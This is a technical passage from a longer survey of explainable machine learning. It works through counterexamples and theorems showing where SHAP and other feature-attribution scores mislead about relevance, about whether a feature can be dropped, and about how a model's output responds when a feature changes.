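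A bigger problem is that the theorem restates the definition of relevance in terms of adversarial examples, so it isn't independent evidence. A feature is relevant exactly when it belongs to a minimal changing set, and the features that a minimal adversarial example changes form such a set. The theorem may persuade people who care about robustness, but it gives a critic who rejects relevance as the standard no new reason to accept it.

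The result also depends on measuring distance by counting how many features change. Suppose x₁ lies between 0 and 10, x₂ lies between 0 and 1, and the class is 1 if x₁ + x₂ ≥ 3. At (0, 0) the class is 0, and x₁ = 0 guarantees it, so feature 2 is irrelevant. By straight-line distance, the nearest adversarial example is (2, 1), which has class 1 and changes the irrelevant feature. It is √5, or about 2.24, away, while the nearest one that changes only feature 1 is (3, 0), at a distance of 3. Huang and Marques-Silva restrict their result to features that aren't real-valued and note that other distances are possible.

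### A different question

The same report examines a published decision tree that diagnoses meningococcal disease from nine features. The disagreement is clear for one patient, who is over five years old, lives in a rural area, isn't vomiting and has no petechiae (small spots caused by bleeding under the skin). The tree predicts the disease. Age and area together are enough for that prediction, and so are age and the lack of vomiting. These are the only two minimal sufficient sets, so the lack of petechiae is irrelevant.

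| Feature value | Relevant? | Exact score |
|---|---|---|
| Over five | Yes | 0.357 |
| No petechiae | No | −0.143 |
| Rural area | Yes | 0.045 |
| No vomiting | Yes | 0.045 |

Huang and Marques-Silva count this as a failure, since an irrelevant feature outranks two relevant ones. But a doctor might say that the lack of petechiae was evidence against the diagnosis, and that the score correctly reflects this. The tree predicts the disease in any patient who has petechiae, so their absence lowers the average prediction.

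Both statements about this patient are true. Relevance concerns what could keep or change the tree's answer, while Shapley values divide up the difference between the prediction when we know nothing about the patient and the prediction when we know everything. We need the relevant features to decide which facts to double-check before relying on the prediction, but we may prefer the Shapley values for seeing which findings pointed towards or away from the disease.

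Huang and Marques-Silva considered the objection that Shapley values and logical relevance might be unrelated. They reply that a feature that determines a prediction can score zero while a feature that plays no part in it gets the largest score. They say it "would mystify" them if the scores had some meaning that made this harmless. The scores do have such a meaning, at least for people who understand it and want that quantity. Each score is a feature's share of the change in the expected prediction between knowing none of the feature values and knowing all of them. The reply works better against Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who presented the scores as measures of each feature's influence on a prediction. Huang and Marques-Silva acknowledge that Štrumbelj and Kononenko never defined "influence" and say they assume its common meaning.

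There may be no single correct notion of irrelevance. Raskutti and colleagues point out that each value function brings its own notion of an unimportant feature. Under one such notion, a feature is unimportant if it doesn't reduce a model's expected error when all the other features are already available. Such a feature can still contribute to smaller sets of features, so Shapley values don't generally identify the features that are unimportant in this sense.

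### Every input counts, and none counts more

Whether a feature is relevant depends on every input, however unlikely. An input that nobody will ever see can be the only reason a feature is relevant or irrelevant. Yu and colleagues' background knowledge, discussed earlier, can exclude impossible inputs. Létoffé and colleagues describe another approach, defining sufficiency over a sample of inputs, such as the training data, instead of the whole feature space.

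Using a sample can change the verdict completely. In the three-feature classifier, x₁ = 0 guaranteed class 0 and irrelevant feature 3 scored 1/12. Suppose that x₁ and x₃ are never both 1 in the sample, but that the other six inputs all occur. The only remaining input with class 1 is (1, 1, 0), which differs from the instance (0, 0, 1) in every feature. Fixing any one feature now guarantees class 0, so all three are relevant. If the six inputs are equally likely, each feature has a Shapley value of −1/18, and the two measures agree. Using a sample answers the objection about unlikely inputs, but it makes relevance depend on the data, as the Shapley value does.

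Relevance is also yes-or-no, whereas people usually think of importance as a matter of degree. *Explainability is Not a Game* itself calls it a "coarse-grained" description, and it can hide differences in importance. For example, another patient in the meningitis tree has petechiae, which alone are enough for the prediction. The longest of the three other minimal sufficient sets consists of age, urban area, seizures and headache. Urban area is therefore relevant, but its Shapley value is zero. This is one of only two I3 failures that Huang and Marques-Silva report for the tree's 768 possible inputs.

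The zero for urban area seems unlikely to mislead anyone, because seizures and headache, which appear in the same set as urban area and no other, score only 0.0016 each. Whether the zero is a failure also depends on what "minimal" means. If we accept only the sufficient sets with the fewest features, petechiae are the only relevant feature and the zero is correct. But age is then irrelevant too, and its score is 0.117, almost as large as the 0.137 for petechiae. Huang and Marques-Silva prove that any feature irrelevant under their definition stays irrelevant under this stricter one. The non-zero scores they object to therefore remain failures, but some of the zeros may not be failures.

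### Uniform inputs and class numbers

The examples treat all inputs as equally likely, which they rarely are in real data. Huang and Marques-Silva say only that a uniform distribution suffices for their purposes. It is enough to refute a claim about every classifier and every distribution, but someone who uses Shapley values with a realistic distribution can still say that they rely on a narrower claim.

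Another possible defence is to change the definition of Shapley values. Some versions replace the average with a baseline, a single reference input that supplies the values of the features not yet fixed. Huang and Marques-Silva reply that in their initial experiments, baselines produced failures far more often than the original definition did. Létoffé and colleagues later argued that two published alternatives to the usual value function also have critical limitations.

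We can check by hand that using a baseline doesn't remove the problem. For the three-feature classifier above, with all inputs allowed again, the baseline (1, 1, 0) gives irrelevant feature 3 a score of 1/6, twice its original score. With the baseline (0, 0, 0), every feature scores zero, including the relevant one. A defender could call the second result reasonable, because the baseline and the instance have the same class and there is no difference to explain. But the defender would again be treating the score as a share of a difference, not as a measure of what forces the prediction.

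The objection to averaging class labels has the clearest answer, because it doesn't apply to two-class examples and Létoffé and colleagues responded to it with the regression models described in the previous section. The objection weakens several of the October 2023 report's new examples, including the four-class one above, but not its results for trained two-class classifiers. An irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one on 151 of the meningitis tree's 768 inputs (19.7%) and on 82 of 486 inputs (16.8%) for a textbook tree that predicts whether fruit is ripe. The report also covers five classifiers represented as decision diagrams, four of them with two classes, and the failure rates ranged from 11.5% to 33.3% of the instances tested.

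These results partly answer the complaint that the counterexamples are artificial, though the models are small and the scores still assume uniform inputs. Huang and Marques-Silva consider the complaint irrelevant because one counterexample is enough to show that a theory is unsound. They suggest that defenders of Shapley values should instead identify families of classifiers for which the values provably don't mislead.

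Létoffé and colleagues quote a recent defence of SHAP by Zezhen He and Yaron Shaposhnik that doesn't address the mathematics. It acknowledges SHAP's limitations but cites its "demonstrated effectiveness", its contributions to discoveries and more than 34,000 citations of the original paper. Létoffé and colleagues reply that popularity can't establish rigour. Citations don't show that the scores rank features correctly, but a method with theoretical flaws can still help people find things that they then confirm in other ways.

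### Suppressor variables

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2026) criticise feature attribution on different grounds in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. They argue that nobody can say whether an explanation is correct until someone has stated the problem it is supposed to solve. Their main evidence concerns suppressor variables, which are features that carry no information about the target themselves but help a model use a feature that does.

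Suppose a disease is related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model may use age to adjust the reading. Age then improves the predictions, so an attribution method may give it a large score. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that older people are more likely to have the disease.

One of their mathematical examples is simple enough to work through with yes/no values. Let the target Y and the feature X₂ be independent coin flips, each 0 or 1, and let X₁ = Y − X₂. The model that computes X₁ + X₂ always recovers Y exactly. There are four equally likely cases:

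| Y | X₂ | X₁ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

X₂ alone doesn't help predict Y, since Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X₂ is. In the last case, the model outputs 1. Its average output is 1/2 if we know neither feature or just one of them, and 1 if we know both. Each feature therefore gets a Shapley value of 1/4, so the suppressor gets half the credit.

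Logical relevance also credits the suppressor, X₂. In the same case, neither X₁ = 0 nor X₂ = 1 alone guarantees the prediction, even when we consider only the four possible inputs. Both features are needed, so X₂ is necessary as well as relevant. Replacing Shapley values with relevance would therefore not satisfy Haufe and colleagues.

Haufe and colleagues base their argument on a formal criterion, the statistical association property, which a method has if a non-zero score for a feature always indicates that the feature is statistically associated with the target. They report proofs that LIME, SHAP, Integrated Gradients and several other methods lack this property, though for Shapley values the result may depend on the value function. In linear models, the weight on a suppressor can be arbitrarily large. In another of their examples, two features have correlated noise and only the first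 carries any signal. With noise variances of 0.8 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.8, the best linear model gives the second feature a weight about as large as the first's, with the opposite sign.

Whether this counts against a method depends on what the user wants to know. An auditor who wants to know whether the recorded age affects the model's output would be right to give age credit. Haufe and colleagues reply that people usually want explanations for purposes beyond the model: to find faults in models and data, to make scientific discoveries or to decide what to change in the real world. They argue that each of these purposes requires the association property. But the property can't be the whole standard, because a method that scored every feature zero would have it.

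They trace the problem to how researchers design explanation methods. LIME's creators, for example, never defined which features it should highlight, so the algorithm serves as its own definition of importance. They argue that axioms provide sanity checks but don't define a correct explanation. They want researchers to state what conclusions a method supports and under what assumptions, and then test it on artificial data where the right answer is known.

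Létoffé and colleagues' rule that only irrelevant features should score zero is the kind of formal criterion that Haufe and colleagues ask for. Relevance is a fair test of scores meant to identify what guarantees a prediction or could change it, and exact SHAP scores fail that test. But people who compute Shapley values may have other purposes.

### What the refutation proves under each reading

| Reading of the exact scores | Status |
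|---|---|
| A feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant to the prediction | Refuted in both directions |
| A feature with a larger score matters more for keeping or changing the prediction | Refuted as a general rule |
| A score is the average change in expected output when features become known in random order | Unaffected, because it is the definition |
| A feature that never affects the classifier's output scores zero | Unaffected, but true only for some value functions |
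| A feature with a non-zero score is associated with the real outcome | Not tested by the refutation, but false for suppressor variables |

The fourth reading needs the qualification because value functions differ in how they treat correlated features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) notes that the guarantee holds for the interventional variant, which fills in the missing features without regard to the fixed ones, but not for the observational variant, which uses the correlations in the data. Suppose a classifier outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, but the two features are always equal in the data and are 1 half the time. At (1, 1), knowing either feature raises the observational average from 1/2 to 1, so both features score 1/4 even though the classifier ignores x₂.

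Huang and Marques-Silva concluded from their first results that Shapley values are not guaranteed to bear any correlation with relevance, and the counterexamples support this. They also drew the stronger conclusion that using the scores to measure importance "should be expected to mislead decision makers". This is partly a claim about how people read the scores, which a truth table cannot prove. It is plausible that the scores would mislead anyone who takes a score of zero to mean that the feature had no influence on the prediction.

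In 2026, Létoffé and colleagues went further and called for reassessing the most significant conclusions in the many publications that rely on SHAP. The refutation is a reason to recheck conclusions that depend on either of the first two readings. A study doesn't depend on either reading if it used the scores only to choose which variables to investigate and then tested them in a separate experiment.

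## Dropping a feature because its SHAP values are near zero

As the switch function showed, a model can depend on a feature that scores zero for one prediction. Many scientists instead average the absolute value of each feature's score over a whole dataset and treat the features with the smallest averages as unimportant.

Some then remove those features. *Interpretable Machine Learning to Predict Metformin-Induced Vitamin B12 Deficiency* kept only the 36 of 50 variables with an average above zero. *A deep learning model for automated assessment of neonates* discarded clinical variables with an average of 0.025 or less and refitted its network on the remaining 95 features. But ranking features seems more common than removing them. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) lists ten scientific applications, most of which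 used the averages to choose top features for a closer look.

For a model with output f, they state the claim used to justify removing a feature. The support is the set of inputs that the data distribution can produce.

if feature i scores zero at every x in the support, then f(x) = f(x′) for all x and x′ in the support that differ only in feature i

This claim is the strong version of "does not matter", restricted to inputs that occur. It is false for the most widely used kind of SHAP score.

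### Two ways to fill in the missing features

The value function needs an average output with the features in S fixed, and there are two common ways to choose values for the others:

- **Observational** (or conditional): average f over the data points that agree with x on S.
- **Interventional** (or marginal): keep x's values on S, take the other values from a randomly chosen data point, and average f over the resulting mixtures.

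If the features are independent, the two versions give the same result, so most of the counterexamples so far didn't depend on the choice. With dependent features, the interventional version evaluates the model on inputs that may never occur. Suppose all the data lie on a ring around the origin. Mixing the coordinates of the rightmost point, (1, 0), and the topmost, (0, 1), gives (1, 1), which is outside the ring, or (0, 0), which is in the hole.

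Researchers disagree about which version to use. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum recommend the interventional version for almost all purposes, because the observational one doesn't separate association from causation. Aas, Jullum and Løland prefer the observational version for risk management, because the interventional one evaluates the model on inputs far from any real data. The observational version can also give a non-zero score to a feature the model doesn't use. *Why Is SHAP Not a Reliable Standalone Explanation Framework for Malware Detection?* (2026) proves that the sign of such a score can flip when only the dataset changes, not the classifier.

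Bhattacharjee and colleagues study only the interventional version, which is more common in practice because it is hard to sample from a conditional distribution.

### A ring and a grid

Their main counterexample uses data that lie on a two-dimensional ring. The function clearly varies with feature 1 along the ring, yet feature 1's SHAP value is zero at every point on it. Off the ring, its SHAP value is not zero.

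A smaller example of the same kind can be worked out by hand. Let each of two features be −1, 0 or 1, and let the model compute f = x₁(1 − 4x₂²). The data consist of four equally likely points, shown in bold:

| | x₁ = −1 | x₁ = 0 | x₁ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x₂ = 1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |
| x₂ = 0 | **−1** | 0 | **1** |
| x₂ = −1 | 3 | **0** | −3 |

At the data point (1, 0), the averages are:

| Features fixed | none | {1} | {2} | {1, 2} |
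|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average output | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The −1 comes from the corners. With x₁ fixed at 1, the value of x₂ comes from a random data point, so it is 0 half the time and ±1 the other half. The average is therefore ½ × 1 + ½ × (−3) = −1. The scores are:

Sv(1) = ½ × (−1 − 0) + ½ × (1 − 0) = 0

Sv(2) = ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (1 − (−1)) = 1

At (−1, 0) the signs are reversed, and at the other two data points every average is zero. So feature 1 scores zero at every data point, while feature 2 has an average absolute score of ½.

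This is the wrong way round. At all four data points the output equals x₁, so we could drop feature 2 without losing anything. If we drop feature 1 instead, the outputs 1 and −1 both occur at x₂ = 0, and the best we can do is predict 0 every time.

Observational scores are correct for this example. In the data, x₁ = 1 occurs only with output 1, so feature 1 scores 1 at (1, 0) and feature 2 scores zero.

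### Why such functions exist

A SHAP score is a weighted sum of values of f, so requiring feature 1 to score zero at a point gives a linear equation in those values. The grid has nine cells and four data points, which gives nine unknowns and four equations. The values in the five cells outside the data appear in the equations but don't affect what the model does with real inputs, so we can choose them to make the equations hold. Suppose we want f = x₁ on the data and 0 in the centre. To cancel the output of 1 at (1, 0), the average of f with x₁ fixed at 1 must be −1, which we get by setting both right-hand corners to −3.

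Bhattacharjee and colleagues searched for counterexamples with linear programming, a standard method for maximizing a linear quantity under linear constraints. They maximized the difference between the outputs of two cells with the same x₂ and different x₁, while requiring zero scores on the data. This produced the ring function, as well as examples on a 3 × 3 grid with four cells in the support and a 4 × 4 grid with eight. When they required zero scores in every cell, including those outside the data, they found no counterexample.

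It is unclear how much this matters for models not designed to deceive. Training does little to control outputs far from the data, but it also doesn't push them to cancel. Raskutti and colleagues discuss the same kind of cancellation for a causal version of Shapley values, and they know of no evidence that it is frequent. However, Slack and others showed in 2020 that someone who wants to hide a model's behaviour can choose its outputs outside the data to make an unfair model look fair.

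### Zero on the extended support

A theorem explains why the linear program found no counterexample on the full grid. The **extended support** contains every combination of feature values that can each occur separately. For the four data points, it is the whole grid, and for the ring, it is the square around the ring. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that feature i scores zero at every point of the extended support if and only if f does not depend on feature i there.

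If every combination of values can already occur in the data, the extended support is just the support, and the original claim is true.

One direction is easy, because changing a feature that f ignores changes none of the averages. For the other direction, they split the score into two parts:

Sv(i) = A f − B f

A f is the weighted average of the value function over all sets that contain feature i, and B f is the corresponding average over the sets that don't. We can think of A and B as operations that turn one function into another. The argument then goes as follows:

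1. B f never depends on xᵢ, because every term in it averages over feature i.
2. If the score is zero everywhere, then A f = B f, so A f doesn't depend on xᵢ either.
3. A turns any function that ignores feature i into another function that ignores feature i.
4. A is invertible, meaning that it never turns two different functions into the same one.
5. On a finite grid, steps 3 and 4 imply that every function that ignores feature i is the result of applying A to some function that ignores it. A f is such a result, and by step 4 it can only have come from f. So f ignores feature i.

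Step 4 is the hard one. The operations that make up A don't commute, so we can't in general choose coordinates that make them all diagonal. Bhattacharjee and colleagues used Lie theory to show that some choice of coordinates makes them all upper triangular, with only zeros and ones on the diagonal. One of the operations leaves f unchanged and has weight 1/d, where d is the number of features, so every diagonal entry of A in these coordinates is at least 1/d. A is therefore invertible, because a triangular matrix with no zero on its diagonal is invertible.

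On the ring, the argument fails at step 2. A f and B f agree only at the data points, so we can't conclude anything about f as a whole.

### Near zero instead of zero

In practice averages are rarely exactly zero. For small averages, Bhattacharjee and colleagues replace the data distribution with the extended distribution, which draws each feature independently from its own values in the data. Suppose f lies between 0 and 1, and the average absolute score of feature i over this distribution is at most ε. Then there is a function g that ignores feature i and satisfies:

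average of (f − g)² over the extended distribution ≤ d²ε

The d² comes from dividing by the number of features in a set. When the features are independent, any function splits into uncorrelated parts, one for each set of features. The score of feature i is the sum of the parts that involve it, each divided by the number of features in its set. In the grid example, the part for feature 1 alone is −x₁ and the joint part is x₁(2 − 4x₂²). At (1, 0) these are −1 and 2, so the score is −1 + 2/2 = 0. Parts can cancel like this at particular points, but because they are uncorrelated, they can't cancel in the mean square over the whole extended distribution. The division shrinks each part by a factor of at most d, so it shrinks the mean square by a factor of at most d².

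This also shows that we can safely drop a feature that scores zero on all the data if the model is additive. Each feature in such a model contributes separately, so there are no joint parts to cancel its contribution, and a zero score on all the data means that the contribution is constant there. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) likewise say in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that SHAP scores can be connected to a prediction only when the model has no strong interactions between features. They want providers to tell users whether a model meets this condition.

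The bound is loose. A model that always outputs ½ has a squared error of at most ¼, so the bound is informative only if ε is below 1/(4d²). With 95 features, that is about 0.00003. If the neonate study's network had outputs on this scale, the study's cut-off of 0.025 would be about 900 times too high.

The proof contains a tighter bound on the error, d² times the average squared score. If there are 20 features and feature i scores ±0.001 everywhere, the published bound is 0.4, which is useless, while the squared version is 0.0004. Averaging the squares is probably better for anyone using the theorem.

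### Shuffling the columns

Shuffling each column of the data table separately is enough to sample from the extended distribution. This keeps each feature's values but breaks the links between features. Shuffling the first column of the four grid points can turn them into (0, 0), (1, 0), (−1, 1) and (0, −1), which include a corner. With many shuffled rows, the average absolute score of feature 1 approaches ½ instead of 0.

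The user then runs the SHAP tool on the shuffled table, using its rows both to fill in missing features and as the inputs to explain. The tool's code doesn't need to change.

The tool's most popular estimator is KernelSHAP, which samples sets of features, fits a linear regression to their worths, and returns the coefficients as scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues, who published their results at the Conference on Learning Theory, proved a version of the bound for it:

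average of (f − g)² over the extended distribution ≤ d²(ε + η)

Here ε is the average that KernelSHAP reports on the shuffled data, and η is the gap between such averages and the values they approach with unlimited samples.

They present this as holding whether or not KernelSHAP approximates the true scores well. The proof never compares KernelSHAP with the true scores, but the bound still depends partly on KernelSHAP's accuracy. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020), the source of the formula for the limit, had already shown that the limit is the exact Shapley value, so η is KernelSHAP's error in the average absolute score. Errors at individual points don't matter if the average is right, but if KernelSHAP gets the average badly wrong, η is large and the bound is useless.

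In 2025, Bhattacharjee and colleagues knew of no results that bounded KernelSHAP's error. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives such a bound. Roughly, the number of sampled feature sets needs to grow in proportion to d log⁴ d for the error to approach its simple large-sample form. The bound covers error from sampling feature sets but not from the limited number of data rows, which also contributes to η.

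### Inputs that never occur

Shuffled rows can be as unrealistic as some of the earlier solver counterexamples. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) notes that drawing every missing feature independently makes this problem worse than in the ordinary interventional version, though the analysts in its study rated the independent version the clearest.

One drawback is that people will keep features they could drop. On the shuffled grid, both features have an average absolute score of ½, so neither looks removable, although feature 2 is unnecessary on the real data. Keeping such features makes sense if the model may later receive unfamiliar combinations of values.

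The other, more serious drawback is that the approximate version's guarantee may not carry over to real data. The exact theorem does carry over, because every real input belongs to the extended support. The approximate version limits only the average error over shuffled inputs, and real inputs may be a tiny fraction of those.

Suppose a model takes 20 yes/no features. Feature 1 is a fair coin flip, and features 2 to 20 always share a single value, set by another fair flip. The model outputs x₁ if features 2 to 20 are all equal, and 0 otherwise. On real data the output is always x₁, so feature 1 is indispensable. After each column is shuffled independently, features 2 to 20 are all equal in only one row out of 262,144 on average. The model then almost always outputs 0, and the average absolute SHAP value of feature 1 is below 0.000004.

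The theorem holds here because a function that always returns 0 is almost perfect on the shuffled rows. But on the real data, the best prediction without feature 1 is ½, with a squared error of ¼. Without shuffling, feature 1's average absolute score would have been 0.275, far above every other feature's, so the remedy can hide a feature that the ordinary average reveals.

In general, if no input is more than C times as common in the data as in the extended distribution, the squared error on the data is at most C × d²ε. C is 2 on the grid and 262,144 in the 20-feature example. Shuffling is therefore most trustworthy when the features are weakly dependent. A cautious user could require both averages to be small, which would catch both examples here, but neither theorem guarantees that this is enough.

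### Testing the removal directly

All of this concerns one fixed function, whereas people who drop a feature usually retrain the model. They need to know whether the remaining features are enough for the retrained model to predict accurately. Shapley values, as noted earlier, don't generally show which features are redundant in this sense.

*MinShap* (2026) addresses redundancy by replacing the average in the Shapley formula with a minimum, so a feature scores zero if it adds nothing to some set of other features. A zero score then identifies a feature that is redundant given all the others, provided that a feature that adds nothing to one set also adds nothing to any larger set. This condition fails for parity. For example, if the outcome is whether two coin flips differ, neither flip is informative alone, so both score zero even though together they determine the outcome.

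Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say there are better methods than SHAP for eliminating features. The most direct is to remove the feature, refit the model and measure the loss. *An interpretable machine learning model for predicting the risk of in-hospital death*, a study of intensive-care patients with brain injuries, used SHAP averages only to decide which features to try removing next. It started with 17 features, removed the three lowest-ranked at a time and re-evaluated the model by cross-validation after each round. The plan was to stop when performance fell significantly or by more than 2%, and the final model had 11 features. A misleading average could have made the search less efficient, but cross-validation would still have measured how each removal affected performance.

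## Predicting how the output responds when a feature changes

People also use attribution scores to predict what would happen if a feature's value changed. For a model with output f and the other features held fixed, this reading makes two claims:

- If feature j has a positive score at x, then f rises as xⱼ increases from its current value.
- If feature j has a score of zero at x, then f stays the same when xⱼ changes a little.

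Both claims are false for SHAP and Integrated Gradients, even for a model with one feature. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result: without further assumptions about the model, no rule for predicting the response from these scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin flip.

Attribution scores are commonly read as predicting how the output responds when a feature changes. *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024) describes how business researchers take the sign of a LIME coefficient to show whether increasing the feature raises or lowers the prediction locally. In the United States, lenders must give "principal reasons" when they refuse credit. Companies typically list the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores, according to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024).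 Cheon and colleagues criticise this practice, but they too describe a feature with a score of zero as one that can change arbitrarily without changing the prediction. The regression model from an earlier section is a counterexample. Its first feature scored zero, but changing it from 1 to 0 raised the output from 1 to 2.

Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example from research on clinical trials. Trial Pathfinder, a system for reviewing the eligibility criteria of cancer trials, treats the criteria as players in a Shapley game. The payoff is the hazard ratio, which compares death rates with and without the treatment. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a criterion's score is its average effect on the hazard ratio across all combinations of the other criteria. Because this is an average, a score near zero doesn't guarantee that dropping the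 criterion would leave the hazard ratio unchanged.

Dropping a criterion that scores zero can still change the hazard ratio. For example, if the ratio is 0.80 with no criteria, 0.90 with only criterion A, 0.85 with only B and 0.75 with both, adding A raises the ratio by 0.10 in one case and lowers it by 0.10 in the other. A's score is the average of these changes, which is zero, but dropping A from the full set raises the ratio from 0.75 to 0.85. Trial Pathfinder can avoid relying on the scores to predict such changes because it can also calculate the hazard ratio for a relaxed set of criteria directly. With the relaxed criteria, the number of eligible patients more than doubled, while the hazard ratio changed by only about 0.05 on average.

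### One feature is enough

Suppose a lender's model estimates the probability of repayment from savings alone, measured in thousands of dollars. The baseline is savings of 0, where each of three possible models outputs 0. The applicant has savings of 6.

| Model | Change per unit, up to 4 | Change per unit, above 4 | Output at 6 | Score | Output at 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.10 | +0.10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
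| B | +0.20 | −0.10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| C | +0.15 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With only one feature, the score must equal the difference between the output at x and the output at the baseline, which is 0.6 for every model. But extra savings would help the applicant under model A, hurt them under model B, and make no difference under model C.

A zero score is no more reliable. If the output rises from 0.5 at the baseline to 0.8 at savings of 3, then falls back to 0.5 at savings of 6, the score at 6 is zero even though the output is falling there. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's sensitivity along the whole path from the baseline, so the rise and the fall cancel.

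The misleading scores in earlier sections came from the way features combine. Here no features combine, but the score can still mislead because it compares the outputs at two points, and this comparison doesn't determine the slope at either point.

### Completeness and linearity

The general theorem covers every attribution method with two properties. Let X be an input drawn from the baseline distribution, which may be a single point.

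**Completeness** means that the scores add up to the difference between the output and its baseline average:

sum of all scores = f(x) − average of f(X)

**Linearity** concerns additive models, in which each feature contributes separately:

if f(x) = f₁(x₁) + … + f_d(x_d), then the score of feature j is the score it would get if fⱼ were the whole model

SHAP is complete because fixing the features one at a time, in any order, moves the average output from the baseline average to f(x). It is linear because, in an additive model, fixing feature j changes only the term fⱼ, and by the same amount whatever the order. Integrated Gradients is complete because the sensitivities along a path add up to the total change in output. It is linear because the sensitivity of an additive model to feature j depends only on fⱼ.

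Together, the two properties leave no freedom in an additive model:

score of feature j = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ(Xⱼ)

So SHAP and Integrated Gradients, given the same baseline, must agree on every additive model, and so must any future method with both properties.

For SHAP, the theorem applies to the interventional version. The observational version isn't linear in this sense when features are dependent. In an earlier example, the model output x₁, but x₂ scored 1/4 because the two features were always equal. The theorem also doesn't cover LIME, because LIME's coefficients need not add up to the required difference.

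### The reading as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat the user's inference from the scores as a statistical test. This covers all rules for reading the scores, including ones less crude than the two claims at the start of this section, such as taking a large score as good evidence or using the pattern across all features.

The test decides between two hypotheses about how f behaves when xⱼ varies within a distance δ of its current value. For example, the null hypothesis might be that f is constant there, and the alternative that it varies significantly. The test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Two numbers measure its performance:

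- **Specificity** is the probability of keeping the null hypothesis when it is true, for the model on which the test does worst.
- **Sensitivity** is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false, again for the worst model.

A perfect test has a sensitivity and specificity of 1. A test that ignores the scores and rejects with probability p has a sensitivity of p and a specificity of 1 − p.

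The theorem needs two assumptions:

1. The baseline sometimes gives feature j a value outside the neighbourhood, that is, more than δ from xⱼ.
2. The class of possible models is rich enough to contain piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight segments joined end to end. Neural networks with the common ReLU activation satisfy this.

Then, for every complete and linear attribution method and every test based on its scores:

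specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Therefore, no test can do better than the biased coin. The first assumption is needed because, if the baseline never left the neighbourhood, a single-feature model would always get a score of zero when f was constant there, so a non-zero score would prove that f varies there.

### How the proof works

The proof constructs two models that behave differently near x but get the same scores:

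1. Take an additive model and keep the terms for all features other than j the same throughout. By linearity, the score of feature j depends only on fⱼ.
2. Inside the neighbourhood, give fⱼ the behaviour that the null hypothesis describes.
3. Outside, continue fⱼ from its value at the nearest edge and add s times the distance from that edge, where s can be any number.
4. By completeness, the score of feature j is fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the baseline average of fⱼ. Changing s changes this average without affecting anything inside the neighbourhood, so we can choose s to produce any score we like.
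5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 with the behaviour that the alternative describes, choosing s to produce the same score.

Suppose the baseline spreads feature j evenly between 0 and 10, the instance has xⱼ = 5, and δ is 1. Between 4 and 6, fⱼ can rise as t − 5, fall as 5 − t or stay at 0. Before the adjustment, all three versions average 0 over the baseline, because any positive values on one side of 5 cancel negative values on the other. The average distance outside the neighbourhood, taken over the baseline, is 1.6, so each model has a baseline average of 1.6s. Each model outputs 0 at the instance, so its score is −1.6s. This is 0.8 for all three models if s is −0.5, and zero if s is 0.

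Any test rejects with the same probability p for both models in such a pair. Its sensitivity is at most p and its specificity at most 1 − p, so they sum to at most 1. Seeing the prediction as well as the scores wouldn't help, because the models in the example have the same prediction, and in general we can add a constant to one model to make the predictions match.

Each of these models has at most three straight segments. Bilodeau and colleagues state on a poster that for every model a test gets right, there is an equally simple one it gets wrong.

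### Recourse and spurious features

The theorem applies to two practical tasks. One is recourse, which means finding a change that would get someone a better decision, such as a loan approval. No test covered by the theorem can do even a simple form of this task, deciding whether f rises or falls as income increases. A refused applicant therefore can't infer from a large negative score for savings that saving more would help.

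The other task is checking for spurious features, such as a watermark that appears in many training images of one class. The classifier may respond to changes in the watermark's pixels even when their scores are near zero, so a developer who relies on those scores could be falsely reassured. Large scores don't prove that the classifier responds to small changes in those pixels either.

Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* that, in general, no single attribution method can be both robust and reliable as a guide to recourse. They call an attribution robust if a small change in the input never causes a large change in the scores. This is a different obstacle to recourse, which doesn't depend on completeness or linearity.

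One feature is enough to show the conflict. Suppose a lender approves values up to 2 and values from 8 upwards, and applicants can change their value by at most 3. An applicant just below 5 can succeed only by moving down, and one just above 5 only by moving up. A score that points each applicant in the right direction must switch from negative to positive at 5. If it changes smoothly, it is zero at 5, where moving either way would succeed. Fokkema and colleagues suggest allowing a method to return several attributions for one input, which would let it show both routes.

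### Linear models, gradients and polynomials

Linear models escape the impossibility theorem because they can't bend outside the neighbourhood. If the output changes by wⱼ for each unit of feature j, the score is:

score of feature j = wⱼ × (xⱼ − average of Xⱼ)

A user who knows the baseline average can recover wⱼ by dividing the score by the difference in brackets, unless that difference is zero. But the score itself can have the opposite sign to wⱼ. Suppose each unit of debt lowers the output by 0.2, the average debt is 3 and an applicant's debt is 1. Debt then gets a score of −0.2 × (1 − 3) = +0.4, although taking on more debt would lower the output. So the claim that a positive score means "more is better" is false even for linear models.

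Additive models with curved terms are an intermediate case. A single score doesn't determine the slope, as the three savings models show. But Günther and colleagues point out in their work on explanation cards that plotting a feature's SHAP values against its own values shows how an additive model's prediction changes with that feature. Each score equals fⱼ(xⱼ) minus the same constant, so the plot has the shape of fⱼ. The user must know that the model is additive and have scores at enough different values of the feature.

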